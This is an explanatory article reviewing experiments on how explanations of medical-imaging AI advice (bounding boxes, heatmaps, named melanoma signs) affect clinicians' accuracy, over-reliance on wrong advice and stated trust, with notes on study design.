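The average error rate can also be below that limit when the rate for one group of patients is above it. Suppose four-fifths of pneumothorax patients have a chest drain, and the AI is wrong for 5% of those patients and 30% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 10%. If clinicians respond to the AI in the same way in both groups, the explanation raises accuracy by 4 points for patients with a drain and lowers it by 1 point for those without one.

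Many studies deliberately include more wrong AI answers than a real product would give, so their overall averages don't apply to a hospital. An assessor can put the two separate accuracies into the formula with the AI's error rate at that hospital, though frequent errors in a study may make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it could not detect harm from wrong advice.

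Measuring the effect of wrong advice also requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 50% to 40%, a study needs about 385 readings with wrong advice in each condition. If the AI is wrong on 10% of images and each clinician reads 50 images, each condition needs 77 clinicians. The real number is higher because readings by the same clinician are not independent.

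### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice that one would have rejected after a proper check, and it can be severe even when the advice comes without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

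Agreement with wrong advice overstates over-reliance, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake alone. In the invented example, clinicians who see the explanation agree with 65% of the AI's errors. If there are only two possible diagnoses, they would have made 30% of those errors without help, so the AI and its explanation account for the other 35 points. A study can measure this more directly by recording clinicians' diagnoses before showing them the advice, then counting how often they change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. It should also count how often they reject correct advice, since a display that made them ignore the AI would eliminate over-reliance.

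Time matters too, but only alongside accuracy. A box that saves four seconds may be helping the doctor check the finding faster, but the time saved could also mean that the doctor has stopped checking, which is dangerous.

### Boxes compared with example images

A randomised online experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. Each physician read eight cases, and the advice was correct for six and wrong for two.

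| AI's advice | Measure | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Physicians' accuracy | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct | Mean time spent on the advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Physicians' accuracy | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Wrong | Mean time spent on the advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The advantage of boxes with correct advice was statistically significant, and the small disadvantage with wrong advice was not. Treating the only 429 readings with wrong advice as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the effect of boxes from 11 percentage points worse to 6 better. Even if boxes were 11 points worse with wrong advice, they would have the higher average accuracy until the AI was wrong about 41% of the time. Boxes seem the better of the two displays, but with either one, physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time when the advice was wrong. The experiment can't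 show whether the explanations caused these errors, because every physician saw an explanation.

Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI's advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that part of the benefit came from physicians checking the advice less before accepting it.

The benefit of a box over an example image varied between findings. With correct advice, 64% of physicians recognised a rib fracture when they saw a box and 46% when they saw an example image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For one of the two pneumothoraces, both were 97%. Each figure comes from a single case, but the pattern makes sense, because a box adds little when most physicians already recognise the finding.

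Three radiologists prepared the explanations, so the boxes may have been better placed than those of a real model. Boxes helped radiologists only when the AI reported low confidence, and other doctors only when it reported high confidence. But the boxes were also tighter when reported confidence was high, so the study can't separate the effect of a tighter box from that of the confidence score beside it.

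### Heatmaps that revealed a model's bias

Although a well-placed box can make wrong advice more convincing, a heatmap that accurately shows a model relying on a shortcut should make a doctor suspicious. Another randomised experiment tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They used a patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

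Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Heatmaps reduced this loss by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. On the central estimates, AI without heatmaps would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of cases had biased predictions. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%.

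The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a warning sign, and an auditor looking through hundreds of maps for shortcuts might notice that they keep highlighting bone, but a clinician who sees three maps while trying to diagnose three patients is much less likely to. Developers should therefore look for shortcuts before release and not count on clinicians to spot them.

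### Named and located signs of melanoma

With a heatmap, the doctor has to guess what the model found in the bright area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that both name and locate what the model found. The model checks for signs such as "grey patterns" and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The screen lists each sign and outlines where the model found it. The dermatologists who advised on the display had found that ordinary coloured heatmaps obscured the lesion. Training encouraged the model to place its Grad-CAM maps on regions that dermatologists had marked.

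The study involved 116 clinicians and all three conditions, with the explanations always last.

| Measure | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AI's diagnosis clearly helped, but the extra 0.9 points with the explanation could easily be chance. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not significant either, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points. The only options were melanoma and a harmless mole, so agreeing with a wrong diagnosis meant misdiagnosing the patient. When the AI was wrong, accuracy therefore fell from 37.0% to 32.1%.

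The AI's accuracy was 81%. If it was therefore wrong on about 19% of the images, clinicians' agreement with its correct diagnoses rose only from about 80% to 82%. The explanations may simply have made clinicians follow the AI slightly more often, whether or not it was right. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained more from the explanations than those who rarely practised it.

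A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain that amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The team suggests the result was better than in 2024 partly because the model was more accurate and the screen showed only its most confident explanation.

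Greater deference to the model could also explain some of this gain. The model's accuracy was 86.5% on its internal test images, higher than the dermatologists' in either phase, so dermatologists who copied it more often would probably have scored better. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement with the model rose from 86% to 87%. All the dermatologists also saw the images again in the second phase, and a second look might have helped even without an explanation. Rotating the images and conditions between groups would have avoided this problem.

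### Other recent evidence

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those with an explainable AI had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those with an AI without explanations (95% interval for the difference, 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases. If that figure is the sensitivity, specificity must have been about 77% with explanations and 68% without, so the explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more disease. This is useful, but a hospital concerned mainly about missed cancers would gain little from it.

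The format of a vision-language model's written explanations seems to affect how much they help doctors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. These results concern text and leave open whether outlining each finding on the image would help further.

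In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and judged the evidence "methodologically fragile". In several studies, concept-based and example-based explanations were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions. Heatmaps and similar methods were more clearly linked to clinicians' opinions than to their decisions. But boxes beat example images in the 2022 experiment, so an assessor can't predict a display's effect from its category alone.

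### Isolating the effect of location

Even a study with all three conditions may not show that location helped. Chanda's team acknowledges that its 2024 results apply only to the combination of named signs and outlines. A fourth condition with the names but no outlines would show what the outlines add.

Another useful control is a deliberately faulty explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an example outside imaging, in which the researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose in ten cases without telling the doctors. For an X-ray, the equivalent would be moving the box to a plausible but wrong place. If doctors did equally well with correct and misplaced boxes, they would be reacting to the presence of a box rather than the evidence inside it. If they did worse with misplaced boxes,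 the hospital would know that location errors affect decisions and could set a stricter pass mark for localisation.

### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Researchers often ask clinicians how much they trust the AI, because this is much easier than measuring their decisions. Four of the seven imaging studies covered by *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with greater trust. Greater trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it, and a useful explanation should lower trust when the AI is wrong.

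In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but did not significantly improve accuracy. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.6 when clinicians agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they disagreed, so the score partly measures agreement. In the 2022 chest X-ray experiment, physicians' ratings of the usefulness of boxes and example images did not differ significantly, even though their accuracy with correct advice differed by 7.5 points between the two.

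*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with clinicians who had used three kinds of explanation for cancer staging. They had the most trust in the kind that followed clinical reasoning. Another kind let them check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when this exposed the AI's mistakes. That was the right response, but the explanation would score lower on a questionnaire because it had helped clinicians find errors.

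Clinicians' ratings of explanations have a similar limitation. In *RadPRISM* (2026), readers judged whether a model's concept labels and attention maps were correct. They accepted 81.6% of its chest-drain labels on one dataset and 91.5% on another. These ratings help check the model's output, but they don't show whether that output would help anyone make a better diagnosis.

### Do online studies reflect clinical work?

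A short online study is very different from a working day in a hospital. Participants have no patient at risk, no queue and often no medical record to consult. In the melanoma follow-up, half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly harmless. Participants also have little time to learn where a particular AI tends to fail.

Responsibility for a real patient could make doctors check more carefully than participants in an online study, while fatigue and months of mostly correct advice could make them check less. A hospital therefore can't predict much about its own staff from the exact percentages in online studies. The difference between two displays is more likely to hold in a hospital, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions, but even that could change under time pressure.

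Research in real clinics doesn't automatically answer the objection. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* collected data from patient care in several German centres, and its AI performed better than the dermatologists. But the study did not examine explanations or how the AI affected the dermatologists' management decisions. As a compromise, studies can use realistic simulation. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared explained and unexplained advice on lung nodules in a set-up designed to resemble clinical practice.

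A hospital that already uses the software could run a more direct test. Radiologists would record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's answer, and the software would show the explanation for a random half of the cases. Months later, the hospital could compare the final readings with confirmed diagnoses, separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. The provisional reading takes extra time and may make radiologists rely less on the AI, so the results would apply best to a hospital that kept that step.
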